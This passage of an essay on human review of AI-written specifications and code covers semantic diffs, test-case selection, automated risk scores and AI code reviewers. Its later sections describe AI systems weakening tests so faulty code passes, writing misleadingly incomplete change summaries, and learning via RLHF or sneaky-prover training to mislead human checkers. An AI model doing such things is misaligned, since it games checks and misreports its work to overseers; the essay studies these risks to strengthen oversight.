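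AWS's check partly solves this problem, because a team can compare each new policy with a fixed reference policy instead of the previous version. In AWS's example, the reference forbids handing certain sensitive roles to another service. Any new policy that permits this fails the check, even if the previous version permitted it too. But the reference is itself a specification, and a person has to judge whether it is right. If an AI system writes a policy from scratch, there is no previous version, and a comparison with an empty policy lists everything the new one allows.

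### Evidence from reviewers

There is reason to expect semantic diffs to help, because they do some of the searching for reviewers. Many of the volunteers who judged robot rules in Siu and colleagues' experiment seem to have found one winning path and stopped looking. But there seems to be no published experiment that compares how many faults planted in changes reviewers catch with and without a semantic diff.

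The closest studies did not measure how well people audit semantic diffs. *Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (2022) presents Collector-Sahab, a tool that adds to a text diff a runtime value that occurs in only one of the two versions. In one case, the text diff showed only a new call to `start()`, and the tool added that a timer that used to stay at 0 now received a value. Eight developers scored such diffs from 1 to 5 for usefulness, clarity and novelty, but did not have to find faults.

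Two of the tool's creators also checked its output for 30 real changes. They confirmed all 30 reported differences and judged 28 of them understandable in a reasonable time. However, 13 of the differences came only from random values, which a reviewer would want to filter out. The tool has a setting that does this.

In *CG-Diff* (2026), seven developers reviewed one change in GitHub's usual view and another in a view organised by which functions call which. They then summarised each change and said how they would split it into smaller ones. The new view rearranges the text of a change but does not show how the change affects the program's behaviour.

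There is even less evidence for code written by AI systems. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a language model to label how agents' changes alter behaviour, such as when a function now exits early on some inputs or silently continues with substituted data. A reviewer would want to know about either, but the labels are the model's predictions, and it can miss real changes in behaviour or report ones that didn't happen.

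DiffTestGen's differences are firmer evidence because they come from running both versions. Hu and colleagues passed them to Testora, a tool that compares each difference with the developer's written description of the change and flags contradictions. This caught bugs that the best earlier methods had missed. The check would work less well if one AI system wrote both the code and the description. An agent that wrongly believed the hospital wanted nurses to have access would describe the change that way, and Testora would find no contradiction.

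## Test cases as explanations of a specification

Even without an earlier version to compare with, a reviewer can look at individual cases that a specification allows and decide whether each is acceptable.

Suppose an AI system specifies a sorting program by saying only that the output must be in order. A program that turns [3, 1, 3] into the empty list [] meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The system then adds that the output must have the same set of elements as the input. But a set ignores repetition, so a program can still drop one of the 3s and return [1, 3]. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input rules out both results.

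| Output for [3, 1, 3] | "In order" | "In order, same set of elements" | "In order, a rearrangement of the input" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| [1, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| [1, 3, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The correct output satisfies all three specifications, so a reviewer who sees only the last row cannot tell which specification she has. The two wrong outputs distinguish the specifications, and anyone who knows what sorting is can see that those outputs are wrong.

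### Choosing the cases

One approach is to show the smallest case that reveals a problem. For example, the first sorting specification allows a program to turn [3] into [], and this case is quicker to read than one with three numbers. *Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool that shows only minimal scenarios and lets the user add to them.

Cases at the edge of a rule are useful too. If an employer counts service in whole months, a policy that grants leave after at least 12 months differs from one that requires more than 12 only for someone with exactly 12. A reviewer who checked only other cases couldn't tell which policy she had, however many she checked.

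If several specifications could be the right one, a tool can look for cases on which they disagree and ask the user about them. Each answer eliminates some candidates. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) proves that N candidates with different meanings need at least log₂ N cases and never more than N − 1. Eight candidates therefore need three cases if every answer halves the number left, and at most seven. All seven may be needed if, for example, each candidate lets a different badge open a door, because learning that one badge should not open it eliminates only one candidate.

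Cunha and Macedo illustrate this with a building that has a secure lab, which only researchers should be able to enter. The original rule merely requires every employee to own a key that doesn't open the lab, so an employee could own a lab key as well. They list four possible repairs, and their tool separates them with two cases:

| Repair | An employee has no keys | An employee has an ordinary key, and a researcher has no lab key |
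|---|---|---|
| Employees have at least one ordinary key and no lab key | Refused | Allowed |
| Employees have no lab key | Allowed | Allowed |
| Employees have no keys at all | Allowed | Refused |
| Employees have at least one ordinary key, and the people with lab keys are exactly the researchers | Refused | Refused |

Two yes-or-no answers can combine in four ways, and each combination fits exactly one repair. The reviewer's answers will therefore always select a repair, even if all four are wrong. Suppose the building's owner also wants nobody to share a key. If neither case shows a shared key, he may accept both and get the second repair, which allows sharing. A case in which two researchers share a lab key would expose the omission, but all four repairs allow it, so a tool that looks only for disagreements between them may never show it.

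Cunha and Macedo's tool produces all its cases in advance, so an expert on the building can judge them in one sitting. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* generates its questions one at a time. To compare two formulas, it first tries short executions in order of length and returns the first one on which the formulas give different results. If it finds none, it runs a complete search, which either finds a longer one or proves that the formulas are equivalent.

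### Judging AI-written code with tests

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cases like these help people judge code. Fifteen programmers each did three short Python tasks. Each task came with five solutions, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. The programmers had to pick the correct solution or say that none was correct.

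The programmers used a different assistant for each task. The first only displayed the five solutions. The second began with two AI-generated tests, each with an input and a proposed output, and the programmer judged whether each output was right. The assistant then removed any solution that conflicted with those answers. The third showed only the input, and the programmer supplied the output.

| | No tests | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
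|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mean time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The gain in correctness was statistically significant only for people who judged a proposed output. Both kinds of test significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time were not significant. On one task, two of the people who failed without the assistant's tests had written their own tests, none of which exposed the bug. Thinking of a revealing case seems to be harder than judging one, much as Siu and colleagues' volunteers seldom thought of the path on which blue loses.

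The tests also shortened the list to three or four solutions. That alone would raise the success rate of a blind guess from 20% to 33% at most, so it probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. More importantly, Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that each caught at least one faulty solution, and an assistant in ordinary use might not produce such tests. The correct solution was also always among the five, so the experiment measured how well people pick the right program from a list, which is a different task from reviewing a single specification.

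People's answers to one question depended on whether they saw a proposed output. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but when people had to supply the output themselves, half answered 0 and half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, some people might have accepted that too. On another task, though, everyone rejected a wrong output, according to which `Hello_world` consists only of lowercase letters and an underscore.

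If the programmer answers incorrectly, the assistant removes every correct solution before the programmer can see it. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test they are unsure about. Their full system also accepts "undefined", which is often the right answer for boundary cases. In one example, the system's top-ranked test used an empty list as input. Of 80 AI-written solutions, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference solution also crashed, because the task description didn't cover empty lists.

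They also ran the system on standard programming problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. The system prioritized tests that split the candidate solutions evenly. For one older OpenAI model, the share of problems on which the top-ranked solution was correct rose from 49% with no questions to 68% after one, 75% after two and 78% after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question or two, which is encouraging for reviewers with little time. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit on how well the system would work for them.

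### When small examples mislead

Fakhoury and colleagues' tests stated the expected behaviour. Other tools show only what a specification permits and leave the user to work out what is wrong with it. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (2017), Danas, Nelson and colleagues studied this with students on a university logic course. The students used Alloy, a program that searches for examples satisfying a specification, or for counterexamples to a claim about it.

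The students had specified a simple method for reclaiming computer memory, which frees an object once nothing refers to it. The method fails if objects refer to one another in a circle, since each keeps the next from being freed. The students looked at counterexamples and had to add a condition ruling out all such circles. Alloy showed 35 students only minimal counterexamples and 25 students only maximal ones, which were as large as the search allowed.

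In the first group, 28 of the 35 students disliked the minimal counterexamples so much that they switched back to ordinary Alloy. Of the seven who kept using them, three ruled out every circle, and three ruled out only objects that refer to themselves. An object that refers to itself is the smallest possible circle, so the minimal counterexamples had drawn attention to a special case. Large counterexamples were no better. Ten students gave up on them, and only two of the remaining 15 found the full solution.

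These results don't show that minimal examples are worse than arbitrary ones, because Danas and colleagues report no scores for students who used ordinary Alloy. The students were also repairing a specification, and Danas and colleagues leave open whether minimal examples help people learn what a specification means. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* describes experiments with online workers and reports that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and hurt in others. A reviewer would be safer also seeing a larger example of the same fault, such as a circle of three objects.

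Danas and colleagues also compared two ways of highlighting the parts of a specification responsible for a result. The broader one, an unsatisfiable core, is close to a minimal justification. The narrower one highlights only what matters for the example on the screen. Of the students who saw the broader highlighting, 79% chose the right repair, compared with 66% of those who saw the narrower one. Six students with the narrower highlighting, and none with the broader, chose a repair that would have broken another part of the specification. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra highlighting made students think about the specification as a whole.

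Online workers who read simpler specifications in English did better with the narrower highlighting. In one specification, 54% identified the responsible rule with the narrower highlighting, compared with 18% with the broader one. In another, 73% did, compared with 43%. In the first, the narrower highlighting marked a single rule, but nearly half of the workers who saw it still chose a different one.

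A follow-up, *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), tested whether people also need to see what a specification forbids. It recruited 848 people online and showed each about a dozen examples of a hidden set of rules, such as who may cook at a fictional dinner party. Some people saw only valid examples, while others also saw labelled invalid ones that each broke exactly one rule. Everyone then had to classify new examples.

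| Rules | Correct after valid examples only | Correct after valid and invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding ritual | 69% | 77% |
| Family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% |

These figures are for people who saw one example at a time, and only the difference for the family dinner was significant. Showing several valid examples side by side made no difference. When people had to pick out the actual rules from a list, no way of presenting the examples gave a clear advantage. So invalid examples may help people recognise good and bad cases without helping them state the rule.

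Dyer and colleagues also tested a larger set of rules, about where people live and work in a small town. The 29 participants whose answers they kept did no better than chance, even though the examples included invalid ones. Participants had to infer every rule from pictures, which is harder than deciding whether one case matches a known intention. But examples alone may not teach a reviewer what a specification means if she doesn't know the system well.

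### Amazon's generated scenarios

Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that asks customers to judge cases in this way. It compares a chatbot's answers with a formal policy, such as an employer's rules on leave. Language models translate the conversation into logic, and software then works out whether the answer follows from the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) contrasts the service's mathematical guarantees with "sampling outputs for quality". Those guarantees depend on the policy being correct, and customers check the policy partly by looking at a sample of cases.

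AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* explains the process. The service generates scenarios that the policy allows and puts the ones most likely to be wrong first. In one example, full-time employees are supposed to qualify for parental leave after 12 months, and the customer sees this:

```
isFullTime = true
tenureMonths = 3
eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

She should give the scenario a thumbs down and explain that employees need at least 12 months. The service then proposes changes to the rules, which she can review before accepting. If she gives a scenario a thumbs up, the service can save it as a test for later versions of the policy.

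A scenario puts the decision in terms a personnel manager understands, and she can still look up the formal logic behind it. But the service generates scenarios from the policy's own rules, so it never shows a combination that those rules wrongly exclude. If a faulty rule implies that part-time employees always have less than 12 months' service, no scenario will include a part-time employee who has been there for two years. The customer has to think of that case and write a test for it.

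Customers can write such tests as questions and answers, which also check the translation into logic. For example, AWS warns that the service might translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24 months. A test can miss this error. If only full-time employees qualify, a part-time employee is ineligible whether she has worked there for 2 months or 24, so a test that expects "No, you aren't eligible" passes even with the wrong translation. A test about a full-time employee with two years' service would expose the error. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies the general problem, in which a wrong formalisation gets the same verdict as a correct one.

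AWS has since automated more of the process. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announces that the service can also write the questions and answers, using the customer's source document. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces more tools for improving a policy with less manual effort. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* describes an assistant that customers can ask to change the policy to address failing tests. AWS's testing guide gives no figures on how often customers reject the scenarios they should reject.

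### Faults outside the sample

Even well-chosen test cases don't show what a specification requires in other cases. For some specifications, no finite list of cases fully determines the meaning. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) notes that this is true even of some linear temporal logic formulas that use only "eventually" and "and".

One specification requires the red and green lights to be on together at some moment. A rival specification requires red to be on at some moment, green at that moment or later, red again at that moment or later, and so on for 1,000 steps. If the lights are ever on together, that single moment satisfies every step, so both specifications hold. If they are never on together, each step needs a new moment, so the rival can hold only in a run of at least 1,000 moments. The two specifications therefore agree on every shorter run, however many a reviewer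 looks at. If the examples included longer runs, someone could write a rival with more steps.

Nobody is likely to write that rival by accident. A random sample of cases gives some assurance against ordinary mistakes. If a specification is wrong in 1% of cases, 100 random cases will all look fine about 37% of the time, and 300 will all look fine about 5% of the time. These figures hold only if somebody draws the cases at random from those that matter and judges each one correctly. A random sample also gives little protection against a fault that is very rare but serious.

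That assurance is lost if the system under review picks the sample. An AI system that wrote "the same set of elements" could display a thousand lists without repeated numbers, each with its correct output, and the reviewer would approve every one. This could happen without any deception, because a system that overlooked repeated numbers when it wrote the specification could easily overlook them again when choosing examples. The same could happen when Amazon's service writes a policy and its test questions from one document, because a misreading of the document could affect both. And when an assistant changes a policy to pass tests that an AI system wrote, the policy and the tests can agree without either being right. De Millo and colleagues had the same worry about programs and specifications.

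One safeguard is to have the software choose cases by a fixed rule, as Cunha and Macedo's does, and to include a rival specification that someone else has written from the original request. Whoever wrote the first specification then can't steer the choice towards cases it handles well. If both writers misread the request in the same way, their specifications will share the mistake, and no case that distinguishes the two will reveal it. The reviewer can guard against that by writing down a few cases, including some that a correct specification should reject, before she sees either one.

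It also helps to check something that covers more than individual cases, as Robin's inequality did for the Riemann proof. Software can describe all the requests that an access policy allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports that such descriptions raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of a user study.

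## Risk-focused summaries in the review of AI-written code

Reviewing test cases, semantic diffs or policy descriptions takes time, and software teams have less and less of it for each change because AI systems write code faster than people can read it. A risk-focused summary could save time by highlighting the few lines most likely to do harm, but the reviewer then depends on whoever chose those lines.

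### Twice as much to review

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

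The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain the whole increase, since He and colleagues' main estimate is that adopting and using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46. But reviewers have to handle every pull request, whatever caused the increase. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

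The table turns He and colleagues' percentages into rough counts, assuming that their earlier percentages apply to early 2025.

| Type of human review | Per 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Same scale, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewed many of these, and the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

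Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those written by people. The two findings about comments could both be true if pull requests are getting longer.

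### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if reviewers were letting more faults through. The share that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. He et al. reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that reviewers still catch faults.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes used to be faulty and reviewers stopped 80 of them. Better AI tools then reduce the faulty changes to 40, but the reviewers, now hurried, stop only 20. In both cases 20 faults get through, so the revert rate could stay the same while the share of faults that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 50%. Whether the audit is meaningful depends on that share, which the company's records don't contain.

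A team also reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Teams rarely revert code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, because a lenient reviewer merges good and bad changes alike.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within two weeks of merging an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers could not see which files each fix touched, so they could not link fixes to the changes that made them necessary.

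### The last file in the list

Reviewers with too little time have to choose where to look, and their software influences that choice. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments than files further down.

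To see whether position also affects what people catch, they asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. They had planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and for half of the participants, roughly, they swapped the two files. One of the bugs was in this code:

```java
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
    discountRate = 0.1;
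}
```

According to the comment above the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code gives customers at level 2 no discount. The other bug was a missing `break`, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

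Only the difference for the discount bug is statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. In that position, 18 participants found the bug and 32 missed it, compared with 34 who found it and 22 who missed it when the file came first. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet nearly three-quarters of them thought that position had not affected whether they found the bugs, so reviewers may not notice when the order of a list influences their review.

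The effect of file order looks small in project histories. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, checked whether files in 330,343 pull requests later needed a bug fix. The rate rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. Alphabetical order also sorts files by type and folder, so some of this difference may come from the files themselves. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file would get a comment fell by about 8.7%.

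A tool that put the riskiest file first could turn this habit to the reviewer's advantage, but it would also make her less likely to find problems in the files it ranked last.

### Reviewing after an AI system has reviewed

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how starting from an AI system's list of problems affects code reviewers. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews without help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written the last kind themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

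| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, mean | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers given these reviews had kept those issues and found half of the rest, as developers did without help, they would have found about 71%, but they found 50%. The issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, but Tufano and colleagues also found that these developers concentrated on the lines it had marked, while developers who started without a review looked in more varied places.

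The extra issues ChatGPT reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and these issues averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. In one program, ChatGPT missed that the code converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Elsewhere, it suggested adding comments to code that was already clear.

ChatGPT's reviews saved no time. Developers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when all the comments were correct, though the differences in time were not significant. Their confidence didn't change significantly either, so those who had searched less widely were no less sure of their reviews.

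With 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects, and current models find far more issues than GPT-4 did. Developers given the complete review kept almost everything on its list and so reported nearly every planted issue, which shows what a much better model might achieve. Reviewers who stop searching miss little if their list is nearly complete, but they need some way to tell whether it is.

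Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and others in which one existing comment about a bug reminded reviewers to look for a kind of bug they usually overlooked, without making them miss other kinds. Reviewers may treat a single comment as a hint but a full review as finished work. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the reviewer has done their own.

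### Meta's risk score

Meta's Diff Risk Score ranks whole changes so that people can focus on the riskiest. It estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious failure in a live service. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that Meta trained a language model on past changes labelled 1 if they caused an incident and 0 if they did not. For a new change, the model reads the title, summary, test plan and code, and the score is the probability it assigns to the label 1.

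Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when some teams stopped nearly all changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a system in which developers can release low-risk changes during a freeze but have to rework high-risk ones, wait, or ask a manager for an exception. Meta (2025) reports that developers released more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024 with minimal effect on its services. By then the company had 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run.

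Meta now also uses the score to help decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had released more than 331,000 changes. A change from the most trusted AI coding tasks can qualify if its score is in the lower half of all scores, while the default limit for changes written by people is the lowest 5%. A change must also pass other checks, including an AI review that must classify every part of it as safe.

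RADAR's changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. One would hope for such results, since these changes were selected for their low risk. The results do not show that RADAR reviews code as well as a person would, because people handled the riskier changes.

Incidents are so rare that even a useful score is wrong about most of the changes it flags. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, put the rate at about two in a thousand, and report that the riskiest 10% of changes include over 40% of those that cause incidents. Taking 40%, 10,000 changes would divide like this:

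| | Changes | Cause an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 12 | 0.13% |

A flagged change is six times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so reviewers should look at flagged changes first. But more than half of the incidents come from changes the score did not flag. Adams and colleagues give a higher catch rate of 60% as an example, and even at that rate, 8 of 20 incidents would come from unflagged changes.

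A reviewer also needs to know which parts of a change are risky. Liu and colleagues highlight the blocks of code with the highest attention weights, which are numbers that show how strongly the model drew on each part of its input. In tests on changes that had caused real outages, the top two blocks contained the lines responsible 53.85% of the time and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. Highlighting a random quarter of the lines would catch a single faulty line about a quarter of the time, so the method did roughly twice as well as chance. A reviewer who read only the highlighted code would still have missed the cause in nearly half of the cases.

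The method also gives a score of zero to any file it recognises as a test, which makes sense for predicting outages because tests seldom cause them. But if an AI system weakened a test so that its own faulty code would pass, the tool would not highlight that test.

Paraspatki and colleagues ran a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 of the riskiest changes. For half of them, Meta added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to release the change without that person's approval or another way of reducing the risk. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason. In this half, reviewers wrote 6% more comments than in ordinary review, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 10% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold. The time from publication to release rose by less than half a percent.

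These results show that people reacted to the warning. Paraspatki and colleagues call their measures, which do not include incidents, proxies. The lower scores are the hardest result to interpret, because the model also reads the author's summary and test plan. An author might lower the score by describing the change better without making the code safer.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has trained a model to write review comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately let it miss some problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms. Developers ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time, and then it catches nothing. They wanted each comment to have a high expected value:

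```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking the comment
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. If a correct comment would save ten hours, a chance of about 5% is enough. A reviewer tuned to be right most of the time would leave many of these more serious possible bugs unreported. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms for their own code, and a team checking a formal specification has good reason to accept many more false alarms than a team checking a web page.

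The formula also leaves out a drawback that appeared in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. When a tool comments on some lines, reviewers may search the others less, so a correct comment about a small problem can do harm by distracting them from a serious one.

The reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs, which helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than a model given only the changed lines. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments. On pull requests written by people, authors made changes in response to 53% of comments. Within OpenAI, 52.7% of comments led to changes.

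These figures show that developers find many of the comments useful. They don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, because nobody knows how many were in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that it didn't comment on. Developers can also act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled that she thought a comment on her own code was mistaken and took an hour to discover that it was correct.

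She also said that people were starting to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe, though she did not think the problem was large yet. The mistake is natural when the tool comments on only about a third of pull requests. A lack of comments might mean that the model checked the code thoroughly, or that it found a possible problem but with too little confidence to report it.

Codex's reviewer is the same model that writes the code, so the two may share blind spots. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because the two kinds of code differ in how hard they are to check. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both so far, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

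### When the author wants approval

An AI system can learn to win approval without anyone intending it to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

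In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, using school-level arithmetic problems. A small "verifier" model learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it. During training, people with little time became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions, even though that model had learned to satisfy only the verifier. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky model's solutions. Training against a verifier can therefore make solutions easier to check, but it makes wrong solutions more convincing when the model's goal is to get them accepted.

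Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, on tasks much smaller than a real code change, so their figures are weak evidence about current systems. The incentive they studied still exists. Trębacz and colleagues train one checker for use during training and another for developers, partly because a model that learns to satisfy its checker may start writing code that is harder to review. Liu and colleagues chose to highlight code instead of having Meta's model explain the risk in words, because the model might make up an explanation.

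### Writing a summary that a reviewer can check

Suppose the AI system that changed the hospital's rule from "doctor and same department" to "doctor or same department" also edited ten other files. Its own summary might be: "Doctors can now cover for colleagues in other departments. Tests updated." Both sentences are true, and a reviewer who relied on them would give nurses access by accident. A better summary would look like this:

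```
CHANGES IN BEHAVIOUR
  Doctors can open records in other departments       access.rules, line 12
  Nurses can open records in their own department     access.rules, line 12

LEFT OUT
  9 files   a script renamed one function; running it again gives the same files
  1 file    a test; tests rarely cause incidents
```

Each claim in the first part links to the code, so the reviewer can check it instead of trusting it. The links have to lead to the code that will run, since a description of the code can differ from it, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript differed from its Lean proof. A link may not be enough if the line is hard to understand. Here the reviewer could also ask for an example of a nurse's request that the old rule refused and the new rule allows.

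The second part gives a reason for each thing the summary leaves out, and she can judge each reason separately. She can confirm the first reason by running the script. RADAR relies on a similar distinction. Meta can approve a fixed script once and accept all its changes, but it checks each change separately when a language model writes them. The reason for leaving out the test is only a generalisation, so she opens the file and finds that the AI system has changed the expected result for a nurse from "refused" to "allowed". "Low risk score" would be an equally weak reason, because more than half of the incidents in the Meta example came from changes with low scores.

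The summary also needs to come from a person or system that did not write the change. If an AI system missed the effect of "or" on nurses when it wrote the change, its summary will leave that effect out. A second copy of the same model may make the same mistake, particularly if it is given the first one's explanation. A different model that starts from the hospital's original request is more likely to catch it. Where a program can compute the differences in behaviour, as Margrave and Cedar Analysis do for access rules, the list of differences does not depend on any model's judgement.

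An independent summary writer can still have the wrong incentive. If a company chooses its summary writer by how quickly reviewers approve changes, it will favour summaries that make changes look safe, much as the feedback in Wen and colleagues' experiment favoured convincing answers. The company could instead plant faults in changes, including in parts the summaries leave out, and choose the writer whose summaries help reviewers catch the most faults.
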